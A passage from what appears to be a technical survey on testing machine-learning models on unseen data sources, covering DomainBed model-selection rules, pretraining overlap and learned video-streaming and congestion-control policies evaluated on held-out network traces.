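Validation on the training sources selects X, leave-one-source-out selects Y, and the oracle selects Z. For the same training method and test traces, the tester would report 0.31, 0.52 or 0.58, depending on the selection method. A company that has no 3G traces yet can use only the first two methods.

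With 20 combinations of settings, as in DomainBed, the rules need the following numbers of training runs.

| Rule | 3G held out | Each of the four sources held out in turn | Three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on the training sources | 20 | 80 | 240 |
| Leave-one-source-out | 60 + 1 = 61 | 244 | 732 |
| Oracle | 20 | 80 | 240 |

The tester can avoid some of these runs by trying the same 20 combinations for every test source. A policy trained only on 4G and Wi-Fi can then be used both when 3G is the test source and broadband is left out, and when those two are swapped. There are six such pairs of training sources, so the tester needs 6 × 20 = 120 runs instead of 240. The other two rules can share their 80 models, which also include the final models for leave-one-source-out. Applying all three rules then takes 200 runs per repeat, or 600 for three repeats. Comparing nine methods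 would take 5,400 runs, which is feasible for a small streaming policy but not for a large pretrained model.

### ERM matched the specialised methods

The main result of DomainBed is the average accuracy on held-out sources, taken over the seven datasets.

| Method | Validation on training sources | Leave-one-source-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
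| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No method beat ERM by more than a point under any model-selection rule. The largest gain, 0.9 points for MMD with leave-one-source-out selection, came from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 68.7 and MMD averaged 68.4.

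ERM also beat the best published results at the time, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. This comparison is less fair, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work and varied the training images more. They say their result does not refute the earlier papers, since other methods might improve with the same techniques. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark paper, draws the stronger conclusion that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. The main table supports this for the eight methods it includes. However, trying 20 combinations of settings for every method may favour ERM, which has fewer settings to search.

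The selection rule made more difference than the training method. ERM scored 3.2 points lower with leave-one-source-out than with validation on the training sources, but about four-fifths of this gap comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. That dataset has only three sources. With one held out for testing and another for selection, each model trains on a single source and cannot learn that the relationship between colour and label varies. On the other six datasets the gap was only 0.8 points, so DomainBed gives little reason to avoid leave-one-source-out when there are more than three sources.

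On Colored MNIST, the selection rule also affects whether IRM appears better than ERM. With validation on the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. With the oracle, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. The oracle results alone would suggest an 11.7-point gain from IRM, but nobody could have obtained that gain without labelled examples from the test source.

WILDS avoids the oracle by reserving some sources for validation, such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. In the streaming example, the tester could train on broadband and 4G, choose settings on Wi-Fi and test on 3G, which would take only 20 runs. However, the model can't train on the validation source, and a single validation source may be unlike the test source. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues got 70.3% accuracy on the test hospital when they chose the model using the fourth hospital and 65.8% when they chose it using the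 training hospitals, though accuracy varied widely between training runs. iWildCam has 32 validation cameras, so the choice depends less on any one source.

### Later claims to beat ERM

Many later papers tested new methods on DomainBed. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) limited each update of the network according to how well the sources agreed on its direction and size. The paper reported a significant improvement on Colored MNIST, but only competitive results elsewhere. Given the results for IRM, a gain on Colored MNIST alone is weak evidence of a general advantage. *PGrad* (Wang, Grigsby and Qi, 2023) trained on the sources one after another, then updated the model along the main directions of the resulting changes. The paper claimed competitive results on seven datasets.

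The claims made for some other methods held up better in an independent comparison. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trained several methods on five DomainBed datasets, starting each from the same version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. ERM averaged 65.5% and CORAL 65.0%. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of the training run, reached 72.2%. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained model, reached 75.0%. CLIPood, which keeps both weights and outputs close to the pretrained model, reached 78.1%.

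These results count against the claim in *ODP-Bench* that no algorithm has significantly improved on ERM. But Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of searching for new ones, so they may have tuned ERM less well than DomainBed did. The pretrained model scored 71.5% without any training on the datasets, 6 points more than after training with ERM. Much of the newer methods' advantage may therefore come from preserving what the model had learned from the web.

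### Has pretraining already covered the test source?

Holding out the sketches in PACS does not test a model on a new source if the model saw millions of sketches during pretraining. DomainBed's own networks had this problem to some extent because, except on the two MNIST datasets, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

Yu and colleagues tested for such an overlap by training the same kind of network in two ways, adjusting either only the last layer or the whole network. Adjusting only the last layer makes the result depend more on pretraining and less on the training sources. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower for more similar collections of images, to measure how much each test source differs from ImageNet.

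| Test source | FID from ImageNet | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ordinary photos | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product photos | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

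On the sources most similar to ImageNet, the network did better when it learned less from the training sources. Yu and colleagues conclude that the scores on those sources mostly reflect pretraining. They recommend either pretraining on images without labels or training from scratch, though datasets such as PACS are too small for training from scratch. The pattern disappeared with one form of label-free pretraining, where adjusting the whole network gave 57.3% on Office-Home and adjusting only the last layer gave 43.4%.

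This doesn't prove that the overlap disappeared too, because features learned without labels may need more adjustment for any classification task, even on a familiar source. With another form of label-free pretraining, adjusting only the last layer gave just 7.5% on Office-Home, which suggests that the features were poorly suited to this kind of training.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) ran a more direct experiment by changing the pretraining data. They hand-labelled 19,000 images from a web collection as photos, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the collection, with a threshold strict enough that about 98% of the selected images would be of the right kind. This gave them 57 million photos and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models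 from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned versions of standard test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on photos was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained with renditions, but it was no less accurate on photos, so it was not worse in general. It still did far better than guessing on renditions, so it generalised to some extent. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from the web collection and found that CLIP still did well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that at least 11 million renditions remained in that training set.

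These models are small by current standards. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that the relative loss was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, and that earlier work found similar robustness across network types trained on the same data. Both points make the result more credible, but extending it to models trained on billions of images is an extrapolation. The researchers also expect the same effect for other kinds of source, but they tested only photos and renditions.

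#### Images the pretrained model had learned well

Teterwak and colleagues compared two groups of images within the held-out sources. Before any further training, they measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of each image and its label. They discarded images with a similarity below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, which often contained the label as text. They then split the rest at 0.21.

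| Model | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO combined with another weight-averaging method | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Reference model, trained on all the sources | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood scored 27.6 points lower on the poorly matched images. The reference model, which had trained on examples from the test source, also scored 15.2 points lower on them, so part of CLIPood's drop is because these images are harder. The remaining 12.4 points are a better measure of how much more CLIPood loses on these images because it has not trained on the test source.

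Teterwak and colleagues call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". These names are misleading because the researchers measured how well the model had learned an image, not whether the image or its source was in the pretraining data. The similarity of a test image to its closest match in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. Poorly matched images also tended to show smaller objects, which could make the images hard for any model.

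The average combines very different results across datasets. On well-matched images from Terra Incognita, where the held-out source is a camera location, CLIPood scored 63.5%, compared with 93.4% for the reference model. On well-matched images from the other four datasets, it was within half a point of the reference model on average. Web-scale pretraining therefore did not make the new camera locations easy, even for images that the model had matched well with their labels.

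Whether overlap with the pretraining data invalidates a test depends on what the tester wants to claim. If a company will deploy the pretrained model on sketches, a test on sketches is fair even if the model saw similar ones before. But the score isn't evidence about kinds of images that were absent from pretraining. To test those, the tester needs sources that were never on the web or were collected after the pretraining data. A small streaming policy that starts from random weights avoids this problem.

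### Does the test source make shortcuts harmful?

A model's shortcuts can still work on a source it has never seen. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is true of many popular benchmarks, and that it explains why ERM does so well on them.

Their argument starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers plot many models by ID and OOD accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line, so models that do better on known sources also do better on new ones. *Accuracy on the Line*, which named the pattern, found it on variants of two standard image datasets and on FMoW and iWildCam, among others. Shortcuts should produce the opposite pattern, because they raise accuracy on known sources and lower it on new ones.

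#### When a shortcut does harm

A small invented example shows when each pattern appears. A classifier predicts whether a video will stall. It can use the buffer level, which gives the right answer 75% of the time on every network, or the time of day, which gives the right answer 85% of the time on the training networks because they are congested in the evening. On a new network, the time of day is right with probability r. If a model relies on the time of day for a share λ of its predictions, chosen at random, and on the buffer for the rest, then

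ID accuracy = 0.75 + λ(0.85 − 0.75)

OOD accuracy = 0.75 + λ(r − 0.75)

| Share of predictions based on time of day | Known networks | New network, r = 0.80 | New network, r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 85% | 80% | 40% |

On the new network with r = 0.80, the time of day (the shortcut) is less reliable than in training but still a better predictor than the buffer (the stable feature). ID and OOD accuracy therefore rise together, and the model that relies most on the shortcut scores highest on the test. On an office network with r = 0.40, where congestion comes during the day, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. In this example, a test can reveal reliance on the shortcut only if r is below 0.75, where the shortcut predicts worse than the buffer.

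Salaudeen and colleagues consider a more general setting and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to shortcuts but lacks such a shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A well-specified test would include enough patients without tubes for this shortcut to fail.

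Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noted a related difference within DomainBed: in Colored MNIST the source changes the relation between image and label, while in the other six datasets it probably changes only the images. *OoD Bench* (2022) likewise separates shifts that change a correlation from shifts that introduce new kinds of images.

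In two of the three Colored MNIST sources, colour usually agrees with the label, and in the third it usually disagrees. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the first two and poorly on the third. Adding another source in which colour usually disagreed brought the worst score much closer to the median. The difficulty thus depended on whether the training data included a source where relying on colour would usually fail.

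#### Objections to the argument

A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line can still be useful. iWildCam shows this pattern, yet the standard model's macro F1 fell by 16 points on new cameras. The dataset therefore measures a real loss and can be used to rank models for new cameras, even if it is a weak test for shortcuts. The WILDS datasets generally come from realistic changes of source, so the criticism applies less to the datasets than to papers that use them as evidence that a method removes shortcuts.

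Using only datasets in which the line breaks down would over-represent harmful shifts, much as WILDS over-represents large drops. The pattern also depends on which models are plotted, since the plot can't show a shortcut's effect if every model relies on it to the same degree. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that a rising line over a whole test set may hide groups of examples for which it fails.

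#### Checking the line before the final test

Accuracy on the line may also explain why validation on the training sources worked well in DomainBed. If ID and OOD accuracy rise together, the settings that do best on known sources will usually do best on a new one. Choosing settings this way would have been a mistake in the silver mine, where the random-split ranking did not hold for new phones and people.

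A tester with several training sources can score each combination of settings in two ways without opening the test source: by validation on known sources, and by the average score on training sources left out in turn. If the two scores rank the settings differently, leave-one-source-out is the safer rule. If they agree, the test source may still differ in a way that the training sources do not. In Colored MNIST, colour usually agrees with the label in two of the three sources. If those two were the training sources, both rules would favour a model that relies on colour, and it would fail on the third, where colour usually does not agree with the label.

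## Network control policies tested on unseen trace sets

Researchers usually compare learned streaming policies with hand-written rules. A rule learns nothing from the training traces, so its score gives a rough idea of how hard a new trace set is. If the rule and the learned policy both do worse on the new set, the set is probably harder in general. If only the learned policy does worse, the change of source is the more likely cause.

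The *buffer-based* rule picks bitrates using only the amount of video in the buffer. Mao and colleagues used a version that tries to keep at least 5 seconds of video there and picks the top bitrate when the buffer exceeds 15 seconds. *RobustMPC* predicts throughput from the last five chunks, lowers the prediction according to its recent errors, and picks the bitrates that should give the best QoE over the next five chunks.

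### Pensieve on other networks

Mao and colleagues' policy, Pensieve, achieved an average quality of experience (QoE) 12% to 25% higher than that of the best existing rule on randomly held-out test traces. They then ran two tests on networks outside the training data.

In the first test, a laptop streamed a video from a server in Boston over a mobile network, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a link between Shanghai and Boston. Pensieve had a higher average QoE than both RobustMPC and BOLA, a buffer-based rule, on all three networks. But each policy played the 193-second video only ten times per network, about half an hour on each, so the averages are imprecise.

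In the second test, Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve only on artificial traces, whose average throughput moved at random between 0.2 and 4.3 Mbps. On the real broadband and Norwegian 3G traces, this version beat RobustMPC and came within 1.6% to 10.8% of a version trained on traces from those two networks. Since both versions were tested on the same traces, the gap measures how much performance drops when the training data comes from a different source. The drop was small, but the test was mild because the real traces covered much the same range as the artificial ones after Mao and colleagues removed recordings that averaged 6 Mbps or more, or that dropped to 0.2 Mbps or less.

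### Puffer's trial with real viewers

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) tested Pensieve on a much larger scale in *Learning in situ*. They created Puffer, the randomised streaming experiment described earlier, which shows live television without telling viewers which policy they have been assigned. The main experiment ran for about seven months in 2019 and covered 458,801 streams, or 8.5 years of viewing. They trained Pensieve on the broadband and Norwegian traces, so Puffer's viewers were a new data source for it.

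| Policy | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu (learned, trained on Puffer) | 0.12% | 16.9 |
| MPC (RobustMPC without the correction for errors) | 0.25% | 16.8 |
| Buffer-based | 0.19% | 16.8 |
| Pensieve (learned, trained on traces) | 0.17% | 16.5 |
| RobustMPC | 0.10% | 16.2 |

(Picture quality is SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original.)

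Pensieve's stalling was statistically indistinguishable from that of the buffer-based rule, and its picture quality was worse. On slow connections it stalled less, but its picture quality was still considerably worse. The new networks may explain this result, but so may a difference in objectives. Yan and colleagues could not change Pensieve to maximise SSIM, so it maximised bitrate, while the other policies used SSIM.

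Fugu provides a better test of how the training source affects performance. It uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk will take to download, and a controller like MPC's then picks the bitrate. Yan and colleagues trained one version on Puffer's own data and another in an emulator that replayed broadband traces. With real viewers, the emulator-trained version did far worse than every other policy. The design and the viewers were the same, so the training data must have caused the difference between the two versions.

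The age of the training data mattered much less. In August, Yan and colleagues compared a version of Fugu's predictor trained in February with one retrained every day, and found no significant difference. But each version had only about 106 to 131 days of viewing, too little to detect a small effect. Only 3% of streams in the main experiment stalled, so even with 1.75 years of viewing per policy, the 95% margin of error on the time stalled was 10% to 17% of the estimate.

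### Congestion control on cellular and Ethernet traces

In *Genet*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained congestion control policies on each of two trace sets and tested them on the other. These policies decide how fast a sender transmits data, and their reward rises with throughput and falls with delay and packet loss. The traces, each about 30 seconds long, came from Pantheon, a public platform for testing such policies.

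| Trace set | Training traces | Test traces |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular | 136 | 121 |
| Ethernet | 64 | 112 |

A policy trained on the cellular traces did worse than BBR, a rule-based scheme, on the Ethernet traces, and so did a policy trained on the Ethernet traces when tested on the cellular ones. If one set had simply been harder, we would expect a loss in only one direction. However, the training sets contain only 68 and 32 minutes of recordings, so larger sets from the same networks might have reduced the losses.

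Training on artificial networks had worked for Pensieve, but it failed here. Xia and colleagues confirmed that the policy did well against BBR on new artificial networks from the training range, but it did much worse than BBR on the real traces of both kinds.

Training on a wider range of networks is an obvious remedy, but it shrank the learned policies' lead over the rules in streaming, congestion control and load balancing (choosing which server handles a request), even when the test networks came from the training range. Xia and colleagues therefore search for simulated networks where the policy trails a rule by the most and add these to the training. This raised performance on new networks from the training range by 8% to 25% for streaming and 14% to 24% for congestion control. They also report gains on recorded traces and real connections, although the method does not directly optimise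 for them.

### How ABRBench divides its traces

Luo and colleagues built two public benchmarks for streaming, ABRBench-3G and ABRBench-4G+. Each combines several existing trace sets, with some split between training and test and others kept entirely out of training.

| Benchmark | Part | Trace sets (number of traces) | Bandwidth (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G | Training | The five test sets (1,828) | 0–45.38 |
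| 3G | Test | FCC-16 (69); FCC-18, Oboe, Puffer-21 and Puffer-22 (100 each) | 0–41.76 |
| 3G | Held out | HSR (34) | 0–44.68 |
| 4G+ | Training | The three test sets (262) | 0–1,890 |
| 4G+ | Test | Lumos 4G (53), Lumos 5G (37), Solis Wi-Fi (24) | 0–1,920 |
| 4G+ | Held out | Ghent (40), Lab (61) | 0–175.91 |

The test sets resemble the in-distribution (ID) tests in WILDS because they contain new traces from the same sources as the training traces. Both benchmarks use a video of 49 four-second chunks. In the 3G benchmark, bitrates go up to 4.3 Mbps and each second of stalling lowers the score by 4.3 points. In the 4G+ benchmark, bitrates go up to 40 Mbps and each second of stalling lowers the score by 40 points, so scores are not comparable between the benchmarks.

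Luo and colleagues compare four rules with four learned policies. They train ten separate models for each learned policy and average the results, which reduces the influence of a lucky training run. They don't report how much the ten models differ. They give a separate score for every trace set because fast networks would dominate an average across sets.

The learned policies are Pensieve, Comyco, NetLLM and SABR. Comyco imitates an MPC expert, and NetLLM adapts a large language model. SABR, Luo and colleagues' method, first imitates an expert and then trains with reinforcement learning. QUETRA is a rule derived from queueing theory.

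| Policy | Average rank, 3G test sets | HSR score (rank) | Average rank, 4G+ test sets | Ghent score (rank) | Lab score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based | 7.2 | 138.9 (2) | 5.0 | 834 (6) | 1,429 (5) |
| BOLA | 6.0 | 137.0 (4) | 5.0 | 912 (5) | 1,343 (6) |
| QUETRA | 4.4 | 132.6 (5) | 7.7 | 567 (8) | 966 (8) |
| RobustMPC | 3.4 | 122.4 (8) | 3.0 | 1,075 (1) | 1,528 (3) |
| Pensieve | 3.8 | 137.8 (3) | 5.0 | 652 (7) | 1,508 (4) |
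| Comyco | 4.8 | 130.2 (6) | 2.0 | 964 (4) | 1,595 (1) |
| NetLLM | 4.6 | 129.3 (7) | 6.7 | 1,035 (2) | 1,307 (7) |
| SABR | 1.8 | 142.2 (1) | 1.7 | 1,024 (3) | 1,561 (2) |

The buffer-based rule has the worst average rank on the 3G test sets but comes second on HSR. RobustMPC has the second-best average rank on the test sets but comes last on HSR. SABR ranks near the top on both, though its developers also chose the held-out sets.

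#### Rank changes that training can't explain

The two largest rank changes on HSR belong to rules, which were never trained and so can't have been fitted to the wrong source. HSR suits the buffer-based rule better than it suits RobustMPC. Ranks also change a lot between trace sets used in training. For example, QUETRA comes last on FCC-18 and first on Puffer-21.

This makes it hard to measure difficulty with a single rule. The next table shows Pensieve's score minus each rule's score.

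| 3G trace set | Lead over RobustMPC | Lead over the buffer-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| FCC-16 | −2.1 | 9.1 |
| FCC-18 | −8.9 | 2.9 |
| Oboe | −5.2 | 8.2 |
| Puffer-21 | 4.8 | 45.0 |
| Puffer-22 | −1.7 | 22.0 |
| HSR (held out) | 15.5 | −1.0 |

Pensieve does better relative to RobustMPC on the held-out set than on any set from its training sources, but it does worse relative to the buffer-based rule there than on any of those sets. A tester who reported only one of these comparisons could claim that Pensieve generalises well or that it doesn't, depending on the baseline.

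On Ghent, Pensieve scores 652 and RobustMPC scores 1,075, a gap of 423 points. Part of this gap may have causes other than Ghent being new. Pensieve also trails RobustMPC by 122 points on Lumos 4G and by 142 on Solis Wi-Fi, although it trained on traces from both. It leads by 131 on Lumos 5G and trails by only 19 on Lab, the other held-out set. To measure the effect of the shift to Ghent, a tester could move 20 of the 40 Ghent traces into training and see how much Pensieve improves on the other 20, as Koh and colleagues did with a slide from the test hospital.

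Even the ranking on known sources depends on how researchers train and test the policies. *ReForge* uses 3G trace sets with the same five names as those in ABRBench. Pensieve beats RobustMPC by an average of 0.22 points per chunk in *ReForge*, or about 11 points over 49 chunks, but loses to it on four of the five sets in ABRBench.

### What is new about the held-out sets

The bandwidths of HSR, Ghent and Lab lie within the range of the training traces. The only test traces that exceed this range come from Lumos 5G, which is one of the training sources. So if the held-out sets are new to the policies, they must differ in some other way, such as how often each bandwidth occurs or how bandwidth changes over time.

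In a hypothetical example, one trace has throughputs of 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1 Mbps, and another has 4, 1, 4, 1, 4 and 1 Mbps. They have the same range, mean and variance. A policy that predicts each value will equal the previous one is right four times out of five on the first trace and never on the second.

*NSMA* compared two learned policies, Pensieve and Merina, with RobustMPC on real traces. Both kept their lead over RobustMPC on a broadband set whose mean and variance differed from those of the training set. The lead disappeared when the training traces were reshuffled, which left their mean and variance unchanged. *NSMA* therefore recommends reporting properties such as autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles earlier ones) for every trace set.

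The experiment shows that two trace sets can have the same means and variances without being equivalent for a policy. But shuffling also makes throughput harder to predict, so there may be less for any policy to learn. If a policy trained on shuffled traces also failed to beat RobustMPC, the cause would be the difficulty of those traces, not distribution shift. Real networks are unlikely to differ from each other as much as a trace differs from its shuffled copy.

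#### Provenance and the size of the split

Luo and colleagues cite the same 2019 paper, *Pitree*, for FCC-18, HSR, Ghent and Lab, so all three held-out sets seem to come from one collection, which also supplied a training set. The original measurements may be independent, but whoever compiled them may have filtered or resampled them in the same way. A tester should check this before treating the three sets as unrelated to the training data or to each other.

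HSR, which has only 34 traces, is also the only held-out set in the 3G benchmark, so a policy that does well on it has passed a test on just one new source.

Luo and colleagues write that 75% of the FCC-18 traces went to training and the remaining 30% to the test set, which adds up to 105%. According to their trace counts, training received about 80% of the divided traces in the 3G benchmark and 70% in the 4G+ benchmark. The percentages are probably a slip. If some traces were in both sets, the FCC-18 test score would be too high, but the scores on HSR, Ghent and Lab would not be affected. Comparing the published files would show whether the sets overlap.

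### Results from 2026

*ReForge* holds out trace sets that differ more from the training data. The researchers trained the learned policies only on the five 3G sets, then tested them on Lumos 4G, Lumos 5G, Solis Wi-Fi and the Norwegian 3G recordings. They also calculated the best score a policy could reach if it knew the future throughput. Scores are QoE per chunk.

| Policy | Known 3G sets | Lumos 4G | Lumos 5G | Solis Wi-Fi | Norway 3G |
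|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.58 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.77 | −0.47 |
| Merina | 1.57 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.62 | −0.22 |
| PaMoE (learned) | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 1.14 | −0.13 |
| RobustMPC | 1.37 | 2.77 | 3.81 | 2.16 | −0.59 |
| Buffer-based | 1.12 | 2.26 | 3.67 | 1.33 | −0.42 |
| Best possible | 1.82 | 3.30 | 4.21 | 2.37 | 0.15 |

The three learned policies score almost the same on the known sets, so those scores don't help in choosing between them. They differ clearly on the new sets, where PaMoE is the best of the three on the Norwegian traces and the worst on the other three sets.

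The best possible score helps to separate the difficulty of a network from the effect of distribution shift. All the policies have negative scores on the Norwegian traces, but even a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would score only 0.15, so this network is hard for any policy. Lumos 5G is easy, since both rules come within about 0.5 points of the best possible score, but the learned policies fall short by 2.6 to 3.2 points.

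Comparing the two studies suggests that the shift between training and test data caused most of Pensieve's failure on Lumos 5G. In ABRBench, Pensieve trained on other traces from Lumos 5G and beat RobustMPC on that set. The comparison is rough because the studies use very different bitrates.

The proposed remedy keeps five existing policies and has a language model revise the rules for switching between them whenever a new network arrives. It accepts a revision only if simulations show an overall gain and almost no loss on any earlier network. This raised the average score over the nine sets from 1.43 to 1.79. Each revision uses 16 recorded episodes from the new network, so the later scores measure how well the system adapts to a network, not how well it handles an unseen one.

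*NetRL* (2026) describes a policy trained on broadband traces and tested, without further training, on two sets of artificial traces with harsher conditions. The policy scored 0.53 and 0.68, which is 32.5% and 30.7% higher than NetLLM. BOLA was a stronger baseline than NetLLM, scoring 0.42 and 0.56, slightly more than the NetLLM scores these percentages imply.

BOLA had scored 0.72 on the standard test set. The researchers attribute its decline to fixed rules that adapt poorly, but slower or less stable networks would lower any policy's score. Without knowing the best possible score on each set, we can't tell how much of BOLA's decline was avoidable. Artificial traces also test a policy only on conditions their designers thought of.

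### What replay leaves out

Keeping a trace set out of training doesn't correct errors in the recording. A held-out trace set may differ from the training data partly because a different policy was running during recording, which can affect the throughput. Recordings made without a streaming policy can also have this problem. Mao and colleagues took their broadband traces from measurements of web browsing, where downloads are often small and may not reach the full speed of the connection.

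Alomar and colleagues try to remove this dependence. At each step t, they separate the observed throughput m_t from the hidden state of the network u_t, such as its capacity:

m_t = F_trace(a_t, u_t)

o_{t+1} = F_system(o_t, m_t, a_t)

Here a_t is the policy's choice and o_t is the state of the player, including its buffer. Ordinary replay leaves a_t out of the first equation. The CausalSim simulator instead estimates u_t from the recording, then uses it to calculate the throughput that a different choice would have produced.

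A single recording doesn't contain enough information to infer the underlying network conditions, u_t, because it shows the result of only one choice at each step. Puffer assigns policies at random, so network conditions are independent of the policy. Alomar and colleagues therefore train the model until its estimates of u_t can't be used to tell which policy was running. On more than ten months of Puffer data, the error in predicted stall rates was at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for an ordinary replay simulator.

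The method needs a randomised trial with several policies, which most trace collections lack. Luo and colleagues link only two of their eleven trace sets, Puffer-21 and Puffer-22, to such a trial, and neither set is held out. The method also assumes that a viewer's choices don't change the underlying network conditions.

Recorded traces may also miss some conditions that real viewers experience. Yan and colleagues replayed broadband traces in an emulator and compared the results with their live trial. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled the least and MPC had the best picture quality. In the live trial, RobustMPC stalled the least and Fugu had the best picture quality. Yan and colleagues suspect that the recorded traces did not vary enough and had too few extreme cases.

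Replay still has the advantage of running every policy on the same traces, which removes the chance differences between viewers that made Puffer's margins of error so wide. This makes it useful for finding small differences between policies on a given set of traces, but a live test is needed to find out whether those differences also appear on real networks.

### Live tests in other places

Puffer's viewers are also a limited source, because its server is in California and only people in the United States can watch. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues built a similar system, ABR-Arena, with servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai (*Into the Wild*, 2025). They paid 11,156 people from 93 countries, who each watched for an average of 2 minutes and 45 seconds.

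The tests covered the buffer-based rule and three learned policies. One was the version of Fugu trained in February 2019. The other two, Maguro and Unagi, were reinforcement learning policies trained on Puffer traces. The results were compared with Puffer's own data from March 2025.

Maguro and Unagi both beat Fugu on Puffer, but in ABR-Arena their stall ratios were about 3.8 and 3.6 times Fugu's, and both ratios exceeded 3% in São Paulo. The buffer-based rule came last on Puffer but stalled about as little as Fugu in ABR-Arena. Fugu's stall ratio was 86% higher in São Paulo than in Ohio.

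One possible reason is that Puffer's data contain few slow connections. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Plume* that in April and May 2021, fewer than 6.5% of Puffer's traces had an average throughput below the bitrate of the highest-quality video. They trained a policy by sampling the rarer kinds of trace more often, and it reduced stalls on Puffer by 75% compared with an earlier leading policy. Maguro, from the same researchers, also uses sampling meant to correct this imbalance, but it did badly in ABR-Arena. As with Fomin's datasets of prompts, reweighting existing data can't add conditions that are missing from it.

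Puffer's audience may also have become easier to serve. Between February 2019 and February 2025, Fugu's stall ratio on Puffer fell by about half without any retraining. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that viewers with poor connections stopped coming back. Paying people to watch avoids this selection, but paid workers may not be typical of a streaming company's customers either.

The results are preliminary. Of the 510 hours of viewing, 302 came from the Zurich server and only 20 from Mumbai. At the average session length, 20 hours is about 440 sessions, or 110 per policy, which is very few for measuring an event as rare as stalling.

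Session length may also partly explain the difference between the two platforms. In the 2019 trial, Puffer's viewers stayed for about half an hour on average, so the first minutes, when the buffer is still filling, counted for much less than they do in ABR-Arena. Fugu may do better in short sessions because it uses connection statistics, which Yan and colleagues found helpful before the player has downloaded many chunks. Hoffman and colleagues could check this by recalculating the Puffer results from only the first three minutes of each session.

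## Driving, game, robot and language-agent policies in unseen environments

When a streaming policy moves to a new network, the video player still works by the same rules, but a policy that drives a car, plays a game or moves a robot arm may face new roads, new objects, a new camera position or new rules. Two tests in "unseen environments" can therefore change very different things, and each supports claims only about the kind of change it tests.

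### Game levels from new seeds

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so researchers can train policies on some seeds and test them on others. CoinRun became the first game in Procgen, which *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced as a collection of games with generated levels. Researchers had previously divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test levels, but the game had so few levels that policies struggled to generalise and progress was hard to measure.

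We can write a level as G(θ, z), where z is the seed and θ is the generator's settings, such as the range of difficulty. If the tester keeps θ fixed and draws the training and test seeds the same way, the test is in-distribution. For example, *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (2021) describes its CoinRun test as a random split of the levels into 400 for training and 600 for testing.

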